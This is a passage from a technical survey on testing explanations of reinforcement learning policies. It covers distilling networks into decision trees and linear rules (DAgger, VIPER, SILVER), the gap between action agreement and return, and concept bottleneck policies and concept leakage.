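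The selection mattered more in a continuous version of the task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With 50 agents in each group, the shuffled explanation gave substantially lower average returns than the real one. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that a random selection covers a small grid well enough but leaves large gaps in a continuous space.

The explanation also includes the values of states, which could speed up learning even if the listed actions were unimportant. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest this may be why random memories helped. Giving one group the actions without the values would separate the two effects.

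Because new agents do the learning, the experiment measures how useful the explanation is for the task, not how faithfully it describes the original agent. Explanations taken from early in the original agent's training helped new agents learn quickly but typically lowered their final performance. A faithful explanation of a policy that hasn't yet learned the task could have the same effect, and it would fail this test because the policy was poor.

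## Distilling a policy into a readable one

A network rebuilt from only the explained features is no easier to read than the original. An evaluator can instead distil the original into a form people can follow. The most common form is a decision tree, which reaches an action through a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball above the paddle?" Another option is a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and compares the total with a threshold. Some researchers use short computer programs. If a small readable policy built on named features matches the original, its builders can offer the features and the rules as an explanation.

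The rules also specify how the features combine, so this explanation is more detailed than a list of features and can fail in more ways. A tree might use all the right features and still do badly because it has too few questions.

### Collecting the right states with DAgger

The simplest way to distil a policy is to record the states it visits, note its action in each, and fit a tree to the records. But the tree's small errors can then compound, and Ross and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Suppose each step of an episode costs at most 1, the episode has T steps, and the rebuilt policy chooses a different action in a fraction ε of the states that the original visits. Then

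extra cost ≤ T²·ε

For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the limit is 100, which is the total penalty for failing at every step, so the formula guarantees nothing. In some tasks, the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects records from the rebuilt policy's states as well:

1. Run the original policy and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
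2. Fit a rebuilt policy to the records.
3. Run the rebuilt policy and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up the action that the original would take in each of these states, and add the results to the earlier records.
5. Fit a new rebuilt policy to all the records, and repeat from step 3.
6. Keep the version that does best in validation.

If an early version of the delivery robot's rebuilt policy swerves into a wall, the next round of records includes states beside the wall and the actions the original policy would take to get away from it. This requires querying the original many times, which is difficult when the original is a person but easy when it is a network.

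With ε now measured in the states that the rebuilt policy visits, the limit becomes

extra cost ≤ u·T·ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the original takes over afterwards. If u is 2, the limit in the example falls from 100 to 2. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and the new limit is no better than the old one.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

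DAgger in its plain form treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a version for decision trees, called VIPER, that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. It uses two quantities from the original policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the original afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from following the original throughout. The weight of a state is

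w(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) of any action)

Suppose the robot is in an open corridor, where driving on leads to a return of 50 and swerving to 49. The weight is 1. Just before an obstacle, swerving leads to 50 and driving on leads to 0, so the weight is 50. VIPER then works as follows:

1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the original instead.
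2. Label each state with the original's action and add it to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the records, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

If the records contain the two corridor states equally often, the one before the obstacle appears about 50 times as often as the other in the training set. A small tree can make only a few splits, and the weighting favors splits that reduce errors in states where mistakes matter. Some networks output only a probability for each action, and for these VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then measures how much the network's probabilities differ between actions, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

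Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong and two simulated control tasks. In their version of CartPole, the cart had to move right while keeping the pole up. The trees' sizes and returns were:

| Task | Original's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21.0 (the maximum) | 21.0 | 769 |
| CartPole | 200.0 (the maximum) | 200.0 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

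In Pong, plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score. At a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459.

The Pong network played from images of the screen, while the tree received named quantities: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position and motion of the player's own paddle. The opponent's paddle was not among them. The tree's perfect score therefore shows that a policy can win without that information, but not that the network ignores it. (What Pong agents rely on in practice comes up in a later section.)

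The same question arises more sharply for the CartPole tree. Its three nodes are one split and two leaves, so it uses only one of the four state features.

A readable policy is much easier to train with the original policy as its teacher. Bastani and colleagues instead used fitted Q iteration to train a decision tree on CartPole from the reward. After 200,000 episodes, its return was only 104.3 out of 200, even though a three-node tree can get the full 200.

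### A worse policy that agrees more often

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial task to show why plain agreement can be a poor target. A row of states runs from −k on the left to k on the right. The agent starts at 0 and can go left, right or down. Each episode lasts T = 3(k + 1) steps. Reaching the right end gives a reward of T − α, where α is small. Reaching the left end gives nothing, but going down from the state just before it gives a reward of T. The agent gets no further reward once it has collected one, left the row or tried an unavailable action.

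Let k = 9, so T = 30, and let α = 0.5. The original policy goes left from 0 to −8, then down, and collects 30. Consider two very simple rebuilt policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States it visits | 0 to −9 | 0 to 9 |
| Visited states where it agrees with the original | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The first policy makes only one mistake, at −8, where it misses the turn to the prize. The second disagrees with the original at every state except 9, because the original would turn back towards the larger prize from any state between 0 and 8. At 9, right is the only available action. The first policy also does better if we count only the states that the original visits. It matches eight of the original's nine choices on the way to the prize, and the second matches none.

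The returns make sense once we add up what each action costs. Bastani and colleagues prove that

performance gap = expected total of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the rebuilt policy's episode

where a is the action that the rebuilt policy takes in s. Always going left costs nothing until −8, where it costs 30. Always going right costs nothing until 8, because up to then there is still time to turn round and collect the larger prize, and the last step costs 0.5.

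VIPER's weights are a cruder measure, because they depend on the worst action in a state rather than the action the tree takes. They wouldn't help in this example, because every state from −8 to 8 has some action that ends the episode with no reward. These states would all have a weight of 30, and the policy that always goes left would still look better. The weights are more useful in a game like Pong, presumably because most single moves do little harm while the ball is far away.

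Agreement and return are therefore different tests, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. The policy that always goes right is the better replacement for the original, but the one that always goes left is better for predicting the original's actions, even though it misses the one decision that earns the reward. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies whose safety they could prove, so return was a sensible target.

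### Rules built from Shapley values

VIPER fits a tree to the original's actions without using any earlier explanation. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, start from Shapley values. Their method, SILVER, turns these scores into a policy:

1. Run the original policy and compute a Shapley value for every feature in each state it visits.
2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, putting states with similar Shapley values together.
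3. Find states that are about equally close to the centres of two clusters, where the original should be undecided between two actions.
4. Fit a linear rule to these boundary states.

Li and colleagues applied SILVER to three networks on CartPole and three on MountainCar, the task with the underpowered car in a valley. One of the MountainCar rules was

f = 0.013 × position − velocity + 0.0033

with the instruction to push left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the car is at rest at position −0.5, f is −0.0032, so the rule pushes it right. If the car is rolling left through the same point at a velocity of −0.01, f is 0.0068, and the rule pushes it left. In other words, the rule mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up momentum.

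Over ten episodes, all three CartPole rules earned the maximum return of 500. On MountainCar, the rule above did slightly worse than its network, and the other two did better than theirs. Those two rules were:

f = 0.35 × position − velocity − 0.3

f = 0.003 × position − velocity − 0.12

In the standard version of the task, both rules would push right at every step, because the position is never above 0.6 and the velocity is never below −0.07, so f can't exceed −0.02 in the first rule or about −0.05 in the second. The car is too weak to get out of the valley that way, so the rules can't have produced the reported returns unless the inputs were on a different scale. Anyone can do this check by hand, which would be impossible with the weights of a network, and that is a point in favour of readable policies.

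The three CartPole rules were similar, with negative weights on all four features. Either the three networks learned similar policies, or the rules describe what the task requires more than what any one network does. We can't tell which from the returns, because they were all perfect.

SILVER was designed for tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to two Atari games, MsPacman with nine actions and RoadRunner with 18. Qian and Zhao labeled each boundary state with the original network's action and fitted trees and linear models to these labels. Each pair of actions had one boundary state, so the models had only 36 training examples in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. These states were chosen because the original network should be undecided in them, so they are unrepresentative of ordinary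 play.

In these results, how often a distilled policy agreed with its network did not reliably predict its return. In MsPacman, one logistic regression (a linear model that gives a probability for each action) agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but outscored it.

Qian and colleagues later dropped the boundary states and trained on every state that the original policy visited in 1,000 episodes. This gives the models far more data. But the Shapley values are no longer used to build the policy, only to describe it, so a good match is no longer evidence that the values are correct.

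The results also show how much the form of the readable policy matters. Given the same 16 features on RoadRunner, a tree kept 98.9% of one network's return, logistic regression kept 90.5%, and ordinary linear regression kept almost none. Linear regression failed because it predicts a single number and rounds it to one of 18 action codes, but neighbouring codes needn't mean similar actions. An evaluator who tried only linear regression might wrongly blame the features.

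A perfect match can also be meaningless. One of the MsPacman networks took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree was a single leaf that matched the network every time without using any features.

### More evidence that agreement and return diverge

Qian and colleagues also found a mismatch between agreement and return on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. For one of their networks, a tree agreed with the original in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the original's return.

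Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods such as VIPER aim for reward at the expense of agreement, which makes their trees poor explanations. Their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the rebuilt policy's action probabilities differ from the original's. They tested it on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the hardest, with eight soldiers on each side, the results were:

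| Rebuilt policy | Action agreement | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, decision tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger, decision tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| FIPE, decision tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Agreement varied by less than three percentage points, while the share of battles won ranged from almost none to nearly four-fifths. The tree with the highest agreement won less than a third as often as the support vector machine.

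These figures don't fit the argument about VIPER very well, because VIPER had the lowest win rate as well as the lowest agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that its weighting discarded examples of rare but important situations. The two most successful policies, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, are also harder to read than a tree. Nearest neighbours compares the current state with stored examples, and a support vector machine draws its boundaries using a selection of them.

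When the original is weak, a readable policy can do better by departing from it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, where a leaf is an end point that gives an action. On most tasks, the tree and the network had similar returns, but there were three large differences:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
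|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the LunarLander network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. This makes the tree a better controller but a poor explanation of why the network scored only 149. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they suspect that the cap on the number of leaves limited the trees' performance. The trees learned from the same states as the networks, so missing features are an unlikely cause.

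The half-cheetah results of Bastani and colleagues are consistent with this. Their tree had almost five times as many leaves and kept 96% of its network's return, compared with 56% here. But their network's return was less than half that of the network here, and it may have been easier to imitate.

A larger tree isn't always necessary. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a network that prevents overloads on a simulated power grid by switching connections at substations. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and averaged a reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, against 37 for the network. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states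 but earned almost the same reward as the single tree.

The improvement may arise because the network chooses its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Having the network always take its preferred action would help test this.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also scrambled each feature in turn to see how much each policy depended on it. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. Scrambling can mislead when features are correlated, as these probably are, but the result suggests that a tree can agree with a network in most states, and outperform it, while relying on different information.

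### A perfect tree with a hidden failure

A distilled policy can achieve high agreement and a high return in tests that miss rare situations. Bastani and colleagues made a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the game ends if the ball gets past the player's paddle. Their network and a tree of only 31 nodes that they distilled from it both kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 episodes.

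To check the tree more thoroughly, they wrote its rules and the ball's motion as linear equations and inequalities, then used a solver to search for any allowed starting state from which the paddle would miss. The solver found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may fail to reach it.

The original network did not fail in this situation. Although the tree had the same perfect return, it was wrong about the network in at least one case, and an engineer who trusted it as an explanation would have looked for a flaw that the network didn't have. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not rule out other failures in the network. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a proof that the tree is safe doesn't apply to the network unless the two always act alike.

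The researchers found two ways to fix the tree. They could add a question at the top that sends the troublesome states to a safer action, or make the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. This is a very good result for someone who plans to use the tree in place of the network. It is less helpful for explaining the network, since the added question came from the researchers and not from the original policy.

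### How large a readable policy can be

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees partly because trees can, in principle, represent very complex policies. This is also a weakness when testing an explanation, because a tree with enough nodes can imitate almost any policy whose actions depend on the features the tree receives. A match by a tree with thousands of nodes is therefore good evidence that the features contain enough information, but weak evidence that the tree offers a readable explanation. A match by a tree with ten nodes would be stronger evidence of a readable explanation, because a small tree has much less freedom to fit the original policy.

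The decision trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) had about 1,800 questions for each agent when limited to 15 levels, and about 4,200 with 20 levels. The paper reports which features appear most often in the questions, the most common being the distance to the nearest target at 18%, and calls this an "interpretable audit trail". That description is reasonable for a single decision, since a person can follow 15 comparisons from the top of the tree to an action. But nobody could hold all 1,800 questions in mind and predict how the agent will behave in general. The percentages also give a question that the policy rarely reaches the same weight as one it uses at every step.

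Readers may not see the tree that passed the test. Qian and colleagues print trees cut to three levels so that they fit on the page, but report agreement and returns for the full trees. The cut trees might do much worse, so an evaluator who wants to present them as the explanation should test them separately.

The features need to be readable too. Dahlin and colleagues distilled networks that drive a simulated racing car into trees that test the brightness of single pixels. A 20-level tree matched over 99% of a network's actions on three tracks and achieved the same return. But knowing that the car turns left when one pixel is darker than some threshold explains very little. The 99% figure may also overstate how well the tree matches the network on new frames, because the researchers split the recorded frames at random, so many test frames probably came only moments before or after a training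 frame. The 16 features that Qian and Zhao extracted from Atari images also have no meaning that a person could name. SCoBots, described in the next section, avoid this problem because the agent itself uses named concepts to make decisions.

If a tree is too large, an evaluator can prune it. Ringer and Tokic start by merging any two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour. Their most successful method then goes further:

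1. Run the tree and count how often it passes through each node.
2. Remove a group of the least-used nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return has fallen too far, put the nodes back, split the group in half and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until the method can't remove any more nodes.

The check in step 3 is necessary because some rarely used nodes are essential, such as those that prevent a crash. On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control, where the network's return was 262, some of the results were:

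| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the network's return and did better than the one with 126. Some of the difference between the two trees is probably noise, because the returns had standard deviations of about 90 to 150. Even so, most of the original 1,024 leaves seem to have contributed little to performance.

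This kind of pruning makes a tree easier to read, but not necessarily a better explanation. The method accepts any change that keeps the return high enough, including one that replaces the network's action with another that works equally well. After hundreds of such changes, the tree could earn almost the same return while agreeing with the network much less often. An evaluator who wants to explain the network should therefore also measure action agreement at each stage, and stop pruning when either return or agreement falls too far.

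Ringer and Tokic also point out that the number of leaves is only a rough guide to readability. People may find a larger tree easier to understand than a smaller one if the larger tree's features are clearer, but the study did not test this with human readers.

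## Forcing decisions through named concepts

A decision tree is only as readable as its inputs. The Pong tree made with VIPER received the ball's position as a number, but a robot's camera supplies only pixels. When a policy works from images, an evaluator can instead train a network whose middle layer consists of named concepts and whose final layers receive only those concepts as input.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In one of their tasks, a network grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Its first part, g, estimates ten clinical quantities, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. Its second part, f, computes the grade from those ten estimates alone. A concept bottleneck policy has the same two parts:

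π(s) = f(g(s))

Here g turns the observation s into concept scores, and f turns the scores into an action. For the delivery robot, g might reduce the camera image to scores for "way blocked" and "door open", and f would choose between driving on and swerving using only those scores.

Training requires observations in which someone has labelled the concepts. The usual loss is

L = L_reward + λ · L_concept

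L_reward is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and L_concept measures how far g's scores are from the labels. If λ is close to zero, the middle layer can hold whatever helps earn reward. If λ is very large, g learns only to match the labels.

Koh and colleagues compare this joint training with two ways of training the parts separately. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's scores. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's scores only when the finished model runs.

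### What the performance gap measures

Researchers usually compare a bottleneck policy with an unrestricted one, which has no concept layer. A small performance gap suggests that the concepts are adequate for the task. But the bottleneck policy is usually new, so the gap provides little evidence about how an existing policy makes its decisions.

Koh and colleagues' results show how different the two networks can be. Their second task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour:

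| Model | Error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the X-rays, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard network. Koh and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which predicts each concept from a weighted sum of the standard network's activations. The probe got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks, and it was also less accurate on the X-rays. The standard network may therefore have reached its answers differently, even where its accuracy was similar.

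If the builders deploy the bottleneck policy, it becomes the original policy. Its actions then depend on the middle layer by construction, but the builders still need to check whether the values in that layer mean what their names suggest.

### SCoBots

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three stages:

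1. List the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Compute relations from these properties, such as the speed of an object or the distance between two objects.
3. Choose an action from the relations and properties. A small neural network learns to do this from reward, and VIPER then distils it into a decision tree.

In the skiing game, for example, one tree steers right when the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

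Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with deep agents, which learn directly from the screen. They trained every agent on 20 million frames and averaged three runs. Some of the SCoBots also had human guidance. The scores were:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
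| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep agents in every game. The unguided SCoBots' results broadly support this, since they scored slightly lower only in Freeway. But the guided SCoBots did clearly worse than the deep agents in Boxing.

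The unguided scores are also the better test of the concepts. For the guided agents, people removed concepts and actions that they considered unnecessary, and in some games they added rewards. In Skiing, the extra reward was for approaching the flags and for speed, and it probably accounts for much of the improvement. (With only the reward for being near the flags, the agent learned to stop between them.)

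The tie in Skiing is meaningless because both unguided SCoBots and deep agents scored worse than a random policy (−17,098). The recovered share would be 100% even though neither had learned the task.

The deep agents also played far below their best. Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots on a newer version of the games that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. On the older version, their deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. Matching a deep agent on the newer version therefore doesn't show that the concepts are enough to match the best play a network can achieve.

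The object positions came from the game's memory, not from the screen. This made the first stage almost perfect, so the scores measure what a policy can do with nearly exact concepts. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. SCoBots that kept the neural network in the last stage learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo.

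### What reads the concepts

Delfosse and colleagues also removed the relations and left only the object properties. This hurt the decision trees in six of the nine games, but it significantly affected the neural versions only in Seaquest. The properties still contain all the information in the relations. A network can recompute the relations from them, but a tree that compares one property at a time with a fixed threshold has great difficulty doing so.

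For example, suppose a paddle and a ball can each be at one of eight heights, and the paddle should move up whenever the ball is above it. A decision tree needs only one test if it is given the relation "ball height minus paddle height", but at least 14 if it is given only the two heights, because it has to handle them case by case. A network can do the subtraction in a single unit.

A poor score can be due to the model that takes the features as input rather than the features themselves, as with linear regression on RoadRunner, so it helps to try a flexible model as well as an interpretable one. If only the interpretable model fails, the concepts contain the necessary information but not in a form that model can use.

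### How many concept labels a policy needs

SCoBots got their concepts for free, but in most tasks someone has to label them. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) try to reduce this work with a method called *LICORICE*:

1. Run the current policy and keep a random sample of the states it visits, since successive frames are nearly identical.
2. Train several copies of the concept network g, and ask for labels in the states where the copies disagree most.
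3. Continue training g on all the labels collected so far.
4. Freeze g and train f from reward.
5. Repeat with the improved policy, which reaches new states.

They tested it on five tasks with image inputs. They report return as a share of the return that the same learning algorithm achieves when it receives the true concepts:

| Task | Labels | Share of return | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
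| CartPole from images | 300 | 28% | 0.15 (squared error) |
| | 500 | 100% | 0.02 (squared error) |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 100 | 77% | 26% |
| | 300 | 99% | 5% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 100 | 96% | 4% |
| | 300 | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 1,000 | 94% | 11% |
| | 3,000 | 100% | 5% |
| Pong | 1,000 | 99% | 65% |
| | 5,000 | 100% | 24% |

An earlier method that labels concepts throughout training used 1 million to 15 million labels on these tasks. LICORICE therefore makes concept policies much more practical.

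The baseline needs some care, because it is not an unrestricted policy. The full gap has two parts:

concept-set cost = J(unrestricted) − J(true concepts)

prediction cost = J(true concepts) − J(predicted concepts)

Ye and colleagues measure how much return a policy loses when it uses predicted concepts instead of the true ones. In CartPole and Pong, the policy with true concepts earned the maximum return, so restricting it to those concepts lost nothing. In the other tasks, an unrestricted policy might do better.

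With 1,000 labels, 65% of the concept values in Pong were wrong, yet the policy earned almost the full return. This is probably partly because each concept has between 88 and 704 possible values and only an exact match counts as correct. A ball position that is off by one pixel counts as an error but hardly matters in play. In Boxing, by contrast, a position within five pixels counts as correct.

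Another possible reason is that f learns to compensate for g's mistakes. If g always reports a height of 40 as 43, f can learn to treat 43 as 40. The policy would then play well, but its concept values would mislead anyone reading them.

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to label the concepts. In Pong, with 5,000 labels, the concept error was similar at 71%, but the policy earned only 13% of the return. The size and consistency of the errors must therefore matter as well as their number. Evaluators should report how far off the concept values are, especially when they can take hundreds of values.

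### Concept leakage

Most concept scores are soft, meaning they are numbers such as 0.8 instead of a plain yes or no. A soft score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. This is called concept leakage, and as in mask leakage, f can use an unintended code.

Suppose some of the robot's corridors have plastic curtains, which it can safely drive through. The only concept is "way blocked", and the people who label the data count a curtain as blocked. Half of the states are clear, a quarter have a wall and a quarter have a curtain:

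| Ahead | Soft score for "blocked" | Rounded | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | clear | drive on |
| Curtain | 0.80 | blocked | drive on |
| Wall | 0.98 | blocked | swerve |

Concept accuracy is 100% after rounding. If f swerves only when the score is above 0.9, it also takes the correct action every time. But a policy given only whether the way is blocked could be right at most 75% of the time, because it couldn't distinguish curtains from walls. An engineer who saw perfect concept accuracy and no performance gap would wrongly conclude that the only information the robot needs is whether its way is blocked.

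*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as this surplus:

leakage = accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts

with negative values counted as zero. In the example, it is 25 percentage points.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced the effect experimentally in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They made artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are true. They then trained a joint bottleneck with only two of the concepts. When those two disagree, the third decides the label, so the true values of the first two aren't enough to predict it.

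They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, the theoretical best for those two concepts alone. The bottleneck reached 0.999. Its two soft scores evidently contained information about the missing concept, and each predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

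*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports even more leakage. On the image dataset MPI3D, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts describing other properties of the scene. An ordinary bottleneck was 99.9% accurate, almost the same as an unrestricted network, while two versions designed to stop leakage were only 24.2% accurate. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly, so concept accuracy did not reveal that about three-quarters of the ordinary bottleneck's performance came from something other than the concepts.

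Leakage seems to matter less when the concepts are informative. On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, the ordinary bottleneck was 77.6% accurate, and the two restricted versions were 75.5% and 73.5% accurate. A policy whose concepts nearly determine the right action would presumably gain little from leakage.

### Reducing leakage

Training g without reference to the task isn't enough to solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two soft scores. The true answer to both concept questions was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A soft score partly reflects how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which gives the second network clues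 about which digit it is.

Independent training should be safer because f learns from true yes-or-no labels, so it can't learn a code. In the curtain example, it couldn't learn to treat 0.80 differently from 0.98. But independent training may lower performance. In Koh and colleagues' bird task, the independent bottleneck's error rate was about four percentage points higher than the joint one's, though some of the joint model's advantage could come from leakage.

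Hard concepts round each score to yes or no before f receives it, which also removes the code in the curtain example. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes them as preventing leakage but somewhat reducing performance. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts can capture a good deal of information about the data.

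Mistakes in hard concepts can also encode information. If joint training led g to label a curtain "clear", the robot would again act correctly every time. But concept accuracy would fall to 75%, so an evaluator could at least see that something was wrong. This is a good reason to report concept accuracy for hard concepts even when the return is high.

Almudévar and colleagues keep soft scores but add a third loss term, which penalises any part of a score that can't be predicted from the true concept. A curtain and a wall should then get the same score for "blocked". With a strong penalty, accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The penalty worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list, and scores trained with the strongest penalty still removed 17.6%.

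### Changing the concepts by hand

An evaluator can also check for leakage by replacing predicted concepts with their true values while the model runs. If f uses the concepts as named, correcting mistakes should improve performance, so a correction that makes performance worse is a sign of leakage. In the curtain example, replacing the score of 0.80 with the true value of 1 would make the robot swerve at a curtain it could have driven through.

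Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary concept bottleneck models, while versions with less leakage benefited more reliably. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that joint training improves initial accuracy but makes interventions less effective.

Ye and colleagues intervened on policies by corrupting the concept values at random, which lowered the return, and then restoring the true values one concept at a time, which raised it again. In the task with the key, changing only whether the door was open was enough to change the agent's action. These results are good evidence that f uses the concepts, but weaker evidence about leakage, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

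Interventions can also show what a concept policy depends on. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) altered agents' concepts in team games and used the loss in performance to distinguish teams that coordinate from agents that act independently. For the coordinating agents, concepts about a teammate's orientation mattered most.

*Prism* (2026) tests a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. In each test, the agent played random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, the win rate fell by only 9.4 percentage points.

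How often a policy uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to the concept's importance. But playing random moves discards everything the agent knows about those positions, not just the concept. The result shows where good decisions matter, much like the state rankings of Pouget and colleagues. *Prism* also overrides the concept while leaving the rest of the policy unchanged, which tests more directly whether the concept affects the choice of move.

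### Channels that bypass the concepts

Some concept policies openly let extra information through. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the final layer receives the concept scores and also a residual, a set of unlabelled numbers that carries other information from the observation:

action = f(concept scores, residual)

The paper calls policies with a residual "soft" and those without one "hard". This distinction is separate from the one between soft and hard concept scores, so a policy can have hard concept scores and still have a residual.

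The residual is useful when the concept list is incomplete, but it weakens the test. A robot with the concept "way blocked" and a large enough residual could earn the full return while ignoring the concept. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this risk by adding a loss term that discourages correlation between the residual and the concepts.

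Removing correlation doesn't remove all shared information. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, but anyone who knows x also knows x². Mahinpei and colleagues found the same problem in a method that decorrelates concept representations. They could still predict each concept from the parts of the network that were supposed to represent other concepts.

Even perfect separation would not make the policy use its concepts. A residual that contains no information about the concepts could still determine most of the actions. The simplest check is to train the policy with and without the residual and compare the returns:

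residual contribution = J(concepts and residual) − J(concepts only)

If the residual's contribution is large, the concepts are not sufficient. If it is small, the concepts can do the task alone, but a policy that has the residual may still use it instead of the concepts. An evaluator can test this by swapping in residuals from other states and measuring how often the action changes.

### Concept completeness

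The tests so far mostly check whether concepts are enough for a task. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) instead examines whether they are enough to account for an existing model's predictions, a property it calls completeness. A set of concepts is fully complete if, once we know the concept scores, nothing else about the input would help us predict the model's output.

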